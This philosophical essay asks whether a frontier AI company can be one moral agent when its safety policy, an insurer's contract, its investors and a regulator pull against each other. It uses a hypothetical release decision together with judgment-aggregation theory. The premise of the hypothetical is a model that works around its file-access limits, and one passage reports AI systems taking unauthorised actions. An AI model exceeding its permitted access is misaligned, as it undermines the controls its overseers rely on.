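# Can a Frontier AI Developer Be One Moral Agent When Its Commitments Conflict?

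## What it means for an AI company to be one moral agent

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models. People talk about such companies much as they talk about persons, saying that a company "decided" to release a model, "promised" to test it, or "should be ashamed" of what followed. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such talk is ever literally true. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, report that business ethicists have reached no consensus on whether corporations are moral agents. The question is harder when the people who run, fund, buy from and supervise a company want it to do incompatible things.

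### A hypothetical release decision

In this hypothetical case, an AI company has finished training a new model and plans to release it on 1 March. Its safety team has found that on some long tasks the model works around limits on which files it may open, and the team wants eight more weeks to find out how often and why. The investors who paid for the training want revenue this quarter. A large insurer has a signed contract for delivery on 1 March, with a penalty for every week of delay. A regulator has written to ask for evidence of testing, and about half the tests are unfinished.

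The company also has a policy, published a year ago, of not releasing any model until the safety team has completed a listed set of tests. It can therefore keep either the contract or the policy, but not both. The board meets on 20 February.

### The terms

According to *Group Responsibility* (List 2019), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List accepts that even a thermostat can count. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) adds that an agent must keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change significantly. A sunflower that follows the sun therefore does not qualify, but a simple robot that finds fallen bottles of different shapes and stands them upright does. The company's test results are part of its picture of the world, and revenue and safe operation are among its goals. A fair check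 of the flexibility Pettit requires is to ask what the company would have done if the safety team had found nothing, or if the insurer had cancelled. The company has that flexibility if its standing arrangements give at least a rough answer.

A group agent is an organised group that is itself an agent, in addition to the people in it. Many groups act together without being group agents. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach carry out a shared plan to form a human chain and save a drowning child. There is no fact about what that group would have done for a child on a crumbling cliff, because nothing organises it for any other occasion. A company has standing roles and rules for making plans, which Peter French calls an "internal decision structure", and these survive changes of staff. If the head of safety resigns the day before results are due to go to the board, someone else presents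 them and the board still decides.

Pettit requires the members only to acquiesce, not to agree. They acquiesce when they knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. They may do so unwillingly, or because they need the wage. An engineer who thinks the release is reckless but prepares the servers anyway is acquiescing.

A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, so others can fairly blame or praise it. Many animals pursue goals but cannot judge a choice right or wrong, and List notes that we don't hold them responsible for anything. The company shows this capacity if its board can ask whether it may expose people to a fault it has not finished measuring, and if the answer can change the release date. Writing ethics memos does not show this capacity if nobody with authority will read them.

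List adds that blaming an agent in a particular case is fair only if the agent had the relevant information, or reasonable access to it, and had control over the choice. A board that never saw the test results can still meet the first condition, because it could have asked for them. The insurer's penalty clause makes delay expensive but still possible, so the company keeps control over the choice, which it would lose if a government order compelled release.

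Unity is the degree to which an agent's judgements, goals and actions fit together, and to which the agent corrects them when they do not. Suppose that the board approves the release because it judges that the model meets the published policy, while the safety committee's minutes record that it does not. The company now holds two incompatible judgements. Its unity is low if nobody is responsible for noticing the conflict, and higher if the general counsel can send the matter back and the board must then withdraw one of the judgements. Pettit describes a routine of this sort, in which a group checks each new vote against its earlier ones and gives up at least one of them if they are inconsistent. A group that is unwilling to give up any of them fails as an agent. A company can therefore have considerable unity even when its board members argue, as long as it resolves contradictions in its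 judgements and actions.

A commitment is an undertaking that gives the company a reason to act which it may not drop merely because acting has become burdensome. Pettit uses "commitment" in a weaker sense, but his account of how groups bind themselves is useful here. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say "I misread my own mind" or "I changed my mind". Avowing the intention gives up the first excuse, and pledging it gives up both. A group never has the first excuse, because its authorised spokesperson's statement makes the intention the group's own rather than describing one it already had. So if the company announces that it intends to ship on 1 March, it may later say that it changed its mind, but it gives up that excuse too if it publishes a pledge that it *will not* release before the tests are complete.

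On Pettit's account, a group can pledge an intention but not a belief, because it doesn't control the evidence. So the company can promise to wait for the results, but not to keep thinking that the model is safe.

Pettit also says that he means commitment as game theorists do, as when a speaker stakes money on the accuracy of his words. In that sense, someone who breaks a pledge loses what they staked. But blame depends on the moral sense of commitment, in which a company that drops its testing policy because the penalty clause turned out to be expensive has broken a commitment, even if its reputation never suffers.

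### Three questions that are often run together

- Is the company an agent at all?
- Is it a moral agent?
- Is it one agent, or several?

A firm that pursued profit with great skill but had no means of weighing right and wrong would be an agent but not a moral agent. A company might also contain several agents. Its safety team and commercial division, for example, might each have a separate budget, aims and methods, and each be coherent, while sharing little beyond a bank account and a brand. Each might then be open to blame for its own conduct, with no single agent above them to answer for the whole. Rovane (2014) argues that the kind of rational unity that makes an individual agent can arise across a whole group, within one human life, or within parts of a human being. If she is right, we can't tell how many agents a company contains from the number of people in it or from the fact that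 it has a single name.

Evidence on one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. A court that enforces the insurer's contract treats the company as a single party, but that is a fact about legal status. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) treats a corporation's power to own property, make contracts and sue as settled convention, but its moral agency as still in dispute. Leaked quarrels among staff bear at most on whether the company is one agent or several, and they are weak evidence even on that question, because members of a group agent need not agree.

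### Pulls from inside and claims from outside

Some of the people pressing the company before 20 February also take part in its decision. The directors vote on it. The founders wrote many of the rules the directors vote under, and may hold board seats themselves. Trustees, where a company has them, may choose some of the directors. Staff run the tests, write the summary the board reads, and release the model or refuse to. List divides such roles into enacting (managers, officials), authorising (directors, owners) and design (founders, policy makers) roles. When people in these roles want different decisions, the conflict is inside the company, whose unity as an agent is in doubt. In a public benefit corporation, part of the conflict is built into the directors' job, because the law requires them to balance shareholders' returns against other interests and a stated public purpose.

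Customers and regulators are mostly outside the agent. A customer's contract gives the company a reason to deliver, and a regulator's letter gives it a reason to test and keep records, but neither the customer nor the regulator has a vote in the company's decisions. A woman who has promised the same Saturday to her sister and her employer is in difficulty, but she is still one person. Outside claims can likewise put a company in difficulty without dividing it into several agents.

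The word "mostly" is there for two reasons. First, List includes "even regulators" among those who may play an authorising role, and a regulator whose approval the company needs before every release does take part in the decision, unlike one who only asks for documents. Second, someone inside the company may have the authority to act on an outside claim. Suppose the head of sales, whose bonus depends on the insurer, can confirm the delivery date without asking the safety team. The insurer's demand then has authority behind it within the company, and the company can end up acting on two plans. The contract has this effect only because there is a gap in the company's own rules.

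Investors can be participants in a company's decisions or outsiders who try to influence them. Boise State University's *How is a corporation organized?* explains that shareholders elect the board, which carries legal responsibility for the corporation, and Pettit counts shareholders among a corporation's members. An investor with enough votes to replace the directors who favour delay is plainly a participant. One who holds a loan, or shares without votes, can plead, threaten to sell, or decline to fund the next model. That threat may influence the board more than any vote would, but the investor, like the insurer, is still putting pressure on a decision that other people make.

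### Group responsibility and shared responsibility

Suppose the board releases the model on 1 March and the fault seriously harms the insurer's clients. Saying that "they" are responsible could mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reserves "collective responsibility" for what a single, unified moral agent, such as a corporation, bears as a whole. Individuals who contributed to the harm as members of the group bear "shared responsibility".

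List illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards throughout, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Those who believe in collective responsibility can say that the company itself was to blame for the way it ran its ships. List does not claim that the shortfall proves them right, because a disaster can cause more harm than anyone is to blame for, as when people die in a stampede that nobody could have foreseen. They must also show that the group is the kind of thing that can bear blame.

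In the release case, the testers reported the fault accurately, a manager cut their report to one page because the board's template allows only one, and the directors read that page. Each of them acted more or less reasonably, but the warning was lost. If any case calls for collective responsibility, this one does, because the fault lay in how the company passes bad news upwards. If the manager had instead left the warning out to protect a bonus, and two directors had known about it, those three would share responsibility as individuals, each for their own part.

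The company may be to blame along with its members. French, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned that blaming a group does not settle whether its members are to blame. Collective responsibility requires a unified moral subject, while shared responsibility requires only people who did something wrong. If the company is really several agents, there may be no single agent to bear collective responsibility.

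### What depends on the answer, and four views of it

Whether the company is one moral agent affects how far others can rely on its promises. If it can bind itself, the insurer and the public have some reason to rely on the contract and the testing policy. If it is only the current balance of power among its factions, they would do better to find out who is likely to win the next argument. The answer also affects who can be blamed. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed recent security incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions. Fourie observes that nobody had ascribed those actions to either the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests. Apologies and penalties raise the same question. Pettit holds that an agent which invites others to rely on it must admit and apologise for the failures it cannot excuse, and List would allow fines and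 limits on a guilty company's permission to operate. An apology makes sense only if whoever offers it did the wrong or can answer for it. A fine on a company that is not an agent may still deter people, but it punishes the wrongdoers only if it happens to reach them.

Four views differ on whether a company can be one moral agent. French, List and Pettit argue, in different forms, that a company can be a moral agent in its own right because its procedures turn the acts and judgements of individuals into decisions of its own. Rovane's work supports the view that a company is one agent to the extent that it works to resolve conflicts among its aims. Individualists hold that only the people in a company are moral agents. The coalition view, from organisation theory, is that a company is a bargain among groups with different aims and has no settled aims of its own.

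## The view that decision procedures make a company an agent

French first argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that decision procedures make a company an agent, and he expanded the argument in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He borrowed a theory of action from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In that theory, one event can have many true descriptions, and it is an action if somebody intended it under at least one of them. Suppose a woman flips a switch, lights the hall and startles a burglar, all with one movement. The movement is her action because she meant to light the hall, even though she didn't know about the burglar. French asks whether three directors raising their hands can also be truly described as a company deciding, for its own reasons, to release a model.

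### Roles and recognition rules

His answer depends on the company's internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is a chart of positions, showing who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as how many directors must be present and who must sign. Others concern policy, and require a decision to fit the aims and practices the company has already adopted.

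Suppose three directors vote for release on 20 February. One wants his bonus, one trusts the head of research, and one is tired of arguing. The board paper recommended release because the model met the testing policy and its revenue would pay for the next model. If the vote followed the rules, the company acted for the reasons in that paper, not the directors' own. An engineer who uploads the model without approval types the same keystrokes as she would for an authorised release, but no rule makes her act the company's.

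French's account requires a corporate decision to fit the company's policy. On a strict reading, a board that votes to release an untested model against the company's published policy has not made a corporate decision, and no company could ever break its own rules. But people who complain of a broken promise usually mean that the company broke it. The account works better if a properly conducted vote counts as the company's act even when it contradicts a policy.

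A sceptic can accept all this and still say that "the company judges the model safe" is shorthand for "most of the directors judge it safe". *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a reason to doubt this.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Suppose the safety team does finish the listed tests before the board meets, and a three-member release committee must judge the results. The company may release the model if and only if two conditions hold: the risk that the model will work around its file limits is below a stated threshold, and engineers have verified the safeguards against this. Member A thinks both conditions hold. B accepts the risk estimate but thinks the engineers tested the safeguards too lightly. C is satisfied with the safeguards but thinks the risk estimate is too low.

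| | Risk below threshold? | Safeguards verified? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, the committee holds that the model meets both conditions for release and also that the company may not release it. This is a discursive dilemma, and it arises because A and B form the majority in favour on risk, A and C form the majority in favour on safeguards, and only A belongs to both.

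The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts. List and Pettit retell their example, in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The first judge finds a valid contract but no breach. The second finds that the defendant did what the alleged contract forbade, but that the contract was invalid. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach. Most of the judges therefore accept each element of liability, even though most find the defendant not liable.

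*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) treats the discursive dilemma as a general version of this legal paradox. List (2012) notes that the dilemma also generalises Condorcet's 18th-century paradox of voting, in which majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2008) names company boards among the bodies that face the problem.

A company that simply adopted the judgements of its majorities would therefore sometimes hold judgements it could not act on. It could truthfully tell the regulator that it considers the risk low and the safeguards sound, and truthfully tell the insurer that it considers the model unfit for release.

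### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule would solve this. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules cannot. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. In the release committee, the separate propositions are that the risk is below the threshold and that engineers have verified the safeguards. A rule takes every member's full set of judgements and produces a set for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it:

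- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgements with one another, so nobody's opinion counts for more because of whose it is.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on how the members judge that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

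The group's judgements must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if the group accepts each proposition under consideration or its denial, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from its other judgements. According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces judgements of this kind. List and Pettit assume that each member's own judgements meet the same standard, which few people's do. This makes the result stronger, because it shows that any such rule can fail even when every member is perfectly rational.

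The release committee shows why the theorem holds for three people. A and B accept the claim about risk, A and C accept the claim about safeguards, and B and C accept that the two conditions do not both hold. Each claim has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two people support a claim, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which claim they support, so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold, because it has rejected the claim that they don't. But this implies that the risk is below the threshold, which the group did not accept.

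Universal domain is needed because the rule could otherwise exclude this pattern of opinions. For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people with opposite views, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both. For groups with an even number, they construct a tie between the claim that both conditions hold and its denial, which the rule must then treat alike.

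The proof does not depend on majority voting. Rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity also satisfy the three conditions, so they too fail for some patterns of opinion. List and Pettit think universal domain is hard to dispute and anonymity is compelling, but they admit that systematicity is a demanding condition.

### What a group can give up

Groups do hold consistent views, so they must be giving something up. One possibility is for the committee to talk until its members' opinions form a certain pattern, which does not require them to agree. List and Pettit report List's result that majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of voters can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no.

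A, B and C cannot stand in such a row. But if B persuades C that the engineers tested the safeguards too lightly, C answers no to everything, and the order A, B, C works. The majority then accepts the risk estimate but rejects the safeguards and the release. These are exactly B's opinions, because the person in the middle of such a row always sides with the majority. The method gives up universal domain, since it works only when opinions happen to allow such an order, and List and Pettit leave open whether discussion reliably produces one.

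A company can instead give up anonymity and let one person settle the matter. If the chief executive's judgements count as the company's, the company contradicts itself only when she does. In a milder arrangement, she decides only when the votes conflict, and those who think she has decided badly can appeal. List and Pettit suggest that company directors implicitly hold this kind of authority, though shareholders could revolt.

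For the argument about agency, the most important way out is to give some questions priority, which sacrifices systematicity. The committee votes on risk and on safeguards, and its judgement about release follows from the results. Both pass, so the committee approves the release, although two of its three members oppose it. List and Pettit describe a case with a wider gap between the group's decision and its members' views. Three workers who own their firm must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim passes by two votes to one, so the firm is committed to a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

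The committee could also vote on release first and then give up whichever earlier judgement conflicts with the result. Logic does not determine which order is right, and people often disagree about which questions are the basic ones. The company releases the model if the committee votes on the conditions first and holds it back if the committee votes on release first, even though the same three people hold the same opinions in both cases. Whoever sets the order therefore has a good deal of power, and a company that sets it after learning how members will vote can get whichever answer it wants.

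A group that doesn't need an answer to every question can give up completeness. List also showed that the group's judgements stay consistent if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, where *k* is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its denial as one. The release committee has three members and three propositions, so support must exceed two-thirds, which means all three members must agree. Nothing in the table has three votes, so the company would keep the model back by default and start paying the insurer's penalty, without having judged that it should. The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what the group's own judgements imply, and List and Pettit reject both because such judgements could hardly guide action.

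### From voting to agency

Under the priority rule, the committee's judgement about release depends on its members' opinions about other questions, not on their opinions about release. Anyone who knew those opinions and the rule could work out the result. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List calls this kind of dependence holistic, meaning that the members' attitudes taken together may fix the group's, even if the group's attitude on a particular question differs from theirs. The sceptic's translation therefore fails, because "The committee judges that the company may release the model" cannot mean that most of its members judge so.

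List's main argument for taking group agency literally rests on how social scientists explain behaviour, and does not rely on the theorem. Economists explain what firms do, and international relations scholars explain what states do, by treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. If social scientists cannot explain an organisation's behaviour otherwise, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it really is an agent, much as gravity's usefulness in physics is a reason to believe in gravity. The reason is provisional because a better explanation might come along. The coalition view offers one in which the company has no settled goals.

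### Whether the company is fit to bear blame

List adapted his conditions for fair blame from three that Pettit set. The agent must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and control which option it takes.

The release decision is morally significant because the fault could harm the insurer's clients. Pettit adds that the agent must be autonomous, and here his argument relies on the discursive dilemma. The committee can approve a release that most of its members oppose, so Pettit counts it as a separate centre of judgement. If its judgement were only a count of its members' judgements, there would be little reason to treat the choice as the committee's own.

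Pettit argues that a group can understand moral questions because it can judge any proposition that its members can put before it and settle by its procedure. B can wonder privately whether it is right to expose clients to a fault that nobody fully understands, so B can also raise the question in committee. But if the committee's form has boxes only for the risk estimate and the safeguards, the company has to change the form before it can address the question. Pettit grants that a group with such rules has only a remote ability to make moral judgements, and he thinks a society that let people set up such groups would be making a serious design mistake.

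Control is harder to establish because a company acts only through people. An engineer releases the model by typing a command, and she controls what she types. If only one party can control an action, the company never controls anything.

Pettit replies that there can be control at two levels. He gives the example of a sealed flask that breaks when the water inside boils. A particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would, so the boiling also helps to explain the break. Similarly, the company makes it almost certain that somebody will release the model when it approves the release, assigns the engineer, and names a colleague to take over if she refuses. The company is responsible for making this almost certain, and the engineer is responsible for being the person who did it.

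How well this reply works depends on whether the company really has a backup. If nobody else has the password, and her refusal would have stopped the release, the company has much less control than it appears to have on its organisation chart.

### Whether the members escape blame

These voting patterns can make it seem that a company may be to blame for a decision when none of its members is. All three workers can say they opposed the pay sacrifice. *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation* (Hindriks, 2009) finds such arguments inconclusive because they take too little account of members who weigh the relevant reasons badly.

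The release committee illustrates his point. Suppose the release was wrong because one of the two conditions did not hold. If the risk was above the threshold, A and B misjudged it. If the engineers had not properly verified the safeguards, A and C misjudged those. Either way, two of the three members misjudged a condition for release. If B read the risk estimate carelessly, B's opposition to the release does not excuse that.

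Hindriks then proposes a method for distributing a company's responsibility among its members. Some responsibility may still remain with the company alone, because members' mistakes can be innocent. If the test reports would have misled any careful reader, A and B may be blameless, while the company may be at fault for how it produces the reports. Whether any responsibility remains depends on why the members went wrong, which the voting paradox alone does not establish. Hindriks's objection is also compatible with the company being an agent, since an agent can share blame with its members.

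### What conflict does to a company's agency

List allows that members may have deep and lasting power struggles over what the group should do, but he denies that this counts against the group's agency, as long as observers still need to treat it as an agent to explain its behaviour. The argument from voting depends on disagreement, because the procedure produces a judgement that belongs to the group by combining members' differing judgements. If A, B and C always agreed, the committee would never reach a judgement that its members did not already share.

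A failure of the procedure defeats group agency. The release committee might tell the regulator that the model meets both conditions and tell the insurer that it does not. It might approve the release by voting on the conditions, cancel it when B and C get a vote on the release itself, restore it when A objects, and continue like this until 1 March has passed. Or it might keep no record of earlier judgements, so that nobody notices when a new one contradicts them. Pettit requires only that an agent be generally reliable, as people are.

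The procedure can still work when an investor's threat influences a vote. Suppose A votes yes on both conditions because a large shareholder has threatened to sell. The committee still reaches a consistent judgement that the company can act on. On French's account, A's private motive is not the company's reason, just as the director's bonus was not. The company may therefore be a well-organised agent that responds to the wrong considerations.

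### Whether consistency is enough

A firm that cannot weigh right and wrong might still be perfectly consistent if it always released products whose revenue would exceed the resulting fines.

The defenders of this view agree that consistency is not enough for moral agency. List regards both companies and AI systems as non-human agents that can pursue goals based on beliefs, and he suggests that a company is itself a kind of AI system, with social rather than electronic hardware. A driverless car can head for its destination without being able to ask whether it ought to go there, and a company can pursue revenue in the same way. List sees no barrier in principle to moral agency in companies or machines. He thinks well-organised companies already have the means for it, including compliance departments and ethics committees. Writing in 2021, he did not claim that any AI system had the means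 for it.

List acknowledges that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design and operate an AI system. A critic may therefore say that when a company seems to respond to moral reasons, some of its members are really the ones responding. List answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, not how it does so. He uses Pettit's idea of "conversability", which an agent has if others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons in return.

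The regulator could test whether the company is conversable by writing that the insurer's clients would bear a risk they never agreed to. The company passes if the committee can reopen the decision, give its reasons, and change the release date if those reasons are poor. A polite reply from a lawyer is not enough if the release goes ahead on a timetable that nobody has authority to reconsider.

List wants regulators to allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. He proposes a similar rule for autonomous AI systems, but would also allow them to operate if full responsibility is transferred to a legal representative. The rule for organisations would be unnecessary if every organised company were already a moral agent. List holds that a company can become one through its procedures, though some critics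 of French and Pettit deny that any company could.

### Whether companies face linked votes

Boards rarely vote on a list of connected propositions. More often they discuss a paper and the chair announces a consensus, so the theorem may seem to have little to do with how companies work.

List and Pettit reply that connected questions can come up at different times. In their example, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say.

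The AI company is in a similar position. It published its testing policy a year ago and later signed the insurer's contract. Suppose that in January it also froze hiring on the safety team. A majority may have supported each decision, and each may have seemed sensible at the time. By February the company cannot finish the tests, deliver on 1 March and keep the freeze, although nobody voted on the three together. A board that works by consensus can have the same problem, especially if different people attend each meeting.

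The theorem applies to any rule that derives a group's judgements from its members' judgements, not only to formal votes. A company with a chief executive or a chain of sign-offs may therefore have avoided the problem by giving up anonymity or systematicity. Pettit likewise allows a group to act under the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a voice it has constructed.

But this reply weakens the case for a separate agent in some companies. That case was strongest where members judged the conditions and the procedure produced a decision that most of them opposed. Where one person decides everything, the company's judgements are the same as hers, and the theorem gives no reason to count another agent beside her. French's argument still has some force, because she acts in a role, under policies that she may dislike and that her successor will inherit, but it has much less if she can ignore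 those policies whenever she likes.

Most companies fall somewhere between a committee that follows its rules and a single ruler. The theorem shows that a group needs some way of reconciling its judgements to act on them reliably, but not that a particular company has one. To find out whether it does, we need to know who in the company must check a new contract against last year's policy, and whether that person can stop the contract if the two conflict.

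## The view that a company is one agent as far as it works to resolve its conflicts

Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, doubts that a rule for combining votes can make a group an agent. In her view, an agent exists where there is a commitment to work out what would be best given everything the agent thinks, and to act on that conclusion, which she calls an all-things-considered judgement. An agent in this sense need not be a single human being, as Rovane argued earlier in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998).

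The argument starts from John Locke, who distinguished persons from human animals and identified a person with a single consciousness. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane keeps Locke's distinction but replaces consciousness with commitment to a unifying project. Building a house is such a project, since the builder must fit today's work to last month's and next month's. A company presumably has no consciousness, so it could be a person on Rovane's account but not on Locke's.

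Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, names three tasks that the commitment involves. The agent has to resolve conflicts among its attitudes by dropping contradictory beliefs and ranking what it values. It also has to identify its options and work out what all its thoughts together imply. She does not expect agents to do this well. People often act without deliberating, and when they do deliberate they usually fall short.

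### Pooling reasons

Rovane's main example is a philosophy department that must set the requirements for its doctorate. If its members vote on each requirement separately, the results may not fit together, for reasons List and Pettit identified in their work on voting. The members could instead vote on coherent packages of requirements. But members may choose the same package for different reasons, so a director of graduate studies who had to explain the language requirement to a student could say only that most of the faculty voted for it.

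The department could attach a written rationale to each package. Rovane answers that a binding rationale must also guide later decisions, and that a group that reliably holds itself to its earlier reasons is deliberating rather than counting votes. The release committee, by contrast, approved a model because each of two conditions had a majority. If the regulator asks why the company accepted a light test of the safeguards, Rovane would look for a reason that the company will apply to its next model too, even if all three committee members have left by then.

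When Columbia's philosophy department reviewed its doctorate, Rovane opposed every standard requirement except the dissertation. Some colleagues wanted examinations, some wanted a serious course in logic, and others wanted one foreign language or two. The department had to weigh all of this together. Confining students to work in English seemed bad, but a language certificate is of doubtful use without real proficiency, and proficiency takes time away from philosophy. If the department decided that a weak language requirement was useless, it also had to ask whether the same was true of logic. Rovane took part in reasoning from considerations she would have set aside if the choice had been hers alone.

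She finds the same practice in the Manhattan Project. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet. He told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend, because their task was to find out what their results meant together, and it would have been absurd to settle that by a vote.

Rovane offers this as a standard, not as a realistic picture of how very large groups decide. The further a group's practice is from the standard, the less clear our grounds are for counting the group as an agent. A frontier AI developer cannot pool the thoughts of its whole staff, but the decision to release one model may depend on what a dozen people know, and it is reasonable to ask whether they pool that knowledge.

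### Whether the safety team deliberates or bargains

The board meeting on 20 February could go in two ways. In one, the head of sales mentions that the insurer will spend its first two months sorting claims letters. The safety team knows that last year's model, which passed every test, can sort letters. Neither fact is enough alone, but together they suggest asking the insurer to accept the older model until the tests are complete. In this version, the safety team is part of the company's deliberation.

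In the other version, the safety team needs eight weeks but asks for twelve because it expects to be bargained down. The head of sales exaggerates the penalty for the same reason. They settle on a four-week delay and two new hires for the safety team, though nobody believes four weeks is the right length. On this question, the safety team is an agent bargaining with other agents, and the length of the delay reflects each side's bargaining power.

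The safety team can keep its own outlook and still count as part of the company. Its members may care about making AI safe whoever builds it, and they might carry on the same work at a rival. Rovane also kept her private view of doctoral requirements, but she stopped insisting that the department reason only from that view. The other side has to stop insisting on its own view too. If the board never reads the safety team's reports, the team may have little choice but to bargain.

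Oppenheimer's instruction may be too strict for a company. Some boards will want the safety team to argue for delay as a barrister argues for a client, because people who have to sound balanced tend to soften bad news. That seems compatible with Rovane's account if someone hears both cases in full and must then reach a judgement for the whole company. The safety team can press its case hard as long as it doesn't hide test results that weaken it.

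Rovane also claims that when the head of safety helps the board to reason from its pooled considerations, that reasoning belongs to the company and is literally not hers. Her own point of view then covers somewhat less than a whole human life. Rovane compares her to a student from a traditional immigrant home who attends an elite New York high school, and who may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school. List and Pettit dismissed a similar idea as little short of comic. Rovane replies that anyone who believes groups can have minds of their own is already committed to it. Rovane (2019) accordingly describes group agency as individual agency on the scale of a group, rather than as something essentially social.

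One can accept her account of unity but reject this part. The head of safety can reason on the company's behalf and still be the person who did the reasoning, just as a translator is responsible for her translation of somebody else's speech. This affects what the head of safety should answer for, but it doesn't settle whether the company is one agent.

### Why conflicting obligations do not divide an agent

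The company has promised the insurer a delivery and promised the public a delay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, thinkers as different as Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. If sound principles never conflict, an agent whose principles do conflict must have gone wrong somewhere, and the company would seem to be such an agent.

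Ruth Barcan Marcus attacked this reasoning in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), using a deliberately silly card game. Two players split a shuffled pack and each turns up the top card. The game has two rules, that black beats red and that high beats low. If the cards are a black king and a red four, the king wins under both rules. If they are a red ace and a black two, the ace wins by rank but the two wins by colour, so the players can't settle who won.

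Marcus still counts the rules as consistent, because the cards could fall so that no such pair ever came up. In her sense, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. This is a weak property, since consistent rules can still conflict often. With an ordinary pack, a red card meets a lower black one on average in 4 turns out of 17, or about six times in a game of 26 turns. A company's lawyers may therefore be right that the contract and the testing policy are consistent, even though the two were quite likely to conflict.

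Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who has two patients in equal need and can save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them, and learning more about the patients would not remove the conflict. But she is still one agent, like the woman who promised the same Saturday to her sister and her employer.

Conflicts can even show that an agent takes its commitments seriously. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)* describes moral commitment as taking a principle or promise so seriously that it shapes what one thinks it possible to do, and suggests that people with such commitments often face moral conflicts. A company that regards its testing policy as advertising, for example, will never feel a conflict between that policy and the delivery date.

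Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, argues against believing in genuine dilemmas, which he defines as situations in which an agent does wrong whatever she does, in a sense that makes blame or guilt appropriate. But the critics' case against the company doesn't depend on such dilemmas. Even if one of the board's options on 20 February is entirely right, the company may have done wrong months earlier, when it signed a contract that it could foresee would clash with its policy.

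### The duty to avoid incompatible commitments

Marcus concluded from her argument that we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that, as far as possible, we can do everything we ought to do. This duty is stronger for a company than for her card players, because a company chooses most of its contracts, while the players cannot choose which cards turn up.

The AI company's duty begins before anyone signs the contract. Someone with the authority to refuse it should check it against the testing policy, and the contract should make delivery conditional on completing the tests. The insurer may want a lower price in return, and it is better for the company to learn what its policy costs while it can still turn the deal down. The company also has to give the safety team enough people to finish on time. A hiring freeze that makes the tests late breaches the duty even if whoever ordered it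 never thought about the insurer. If a clash looks likely, the company should warn the insurer and the regulator while they can still change their plans.

Marcus's principle alone allows a company to avoid conflicts by promising nothing. If a company fills its testing policy with "aims to" and "where practicable", the policy will rarely conflict with a contract. But this would not remove the conflict between revenue and safety, because a company that sells a possibly dangerous product owes its customers' clients some care whether or not it has promised any. Weakening a firm policy to make room for a contract also betrays the trust of people who have relied on it.

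Even a careful company will sometimes find that its commitments conflict. The safety team might discover the fault in February through a test that nobody could have run in the autumn. The company would be blameless for the conflict but would still have to disappoint somebody.

### What a company owes after it has chosen

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams argued that conflicts of obligation are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true has a reason to give one up, and no cause to regret losing it. If she has two desires that she cannot satisfy together, she may act on one and still feel the other. Likewise, he argued, an obligation can survive a decision not to act on it, and a person can reasonably regret breaking it while believing that she chose for the best.

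The contrast fits Rovane's first task, in which an agent drops contradictory beliefs but only ranks its values. A value that comes second still counts. So the board can judge, all things considered, that the company should wait for the tests, and still owe something to the insurer.

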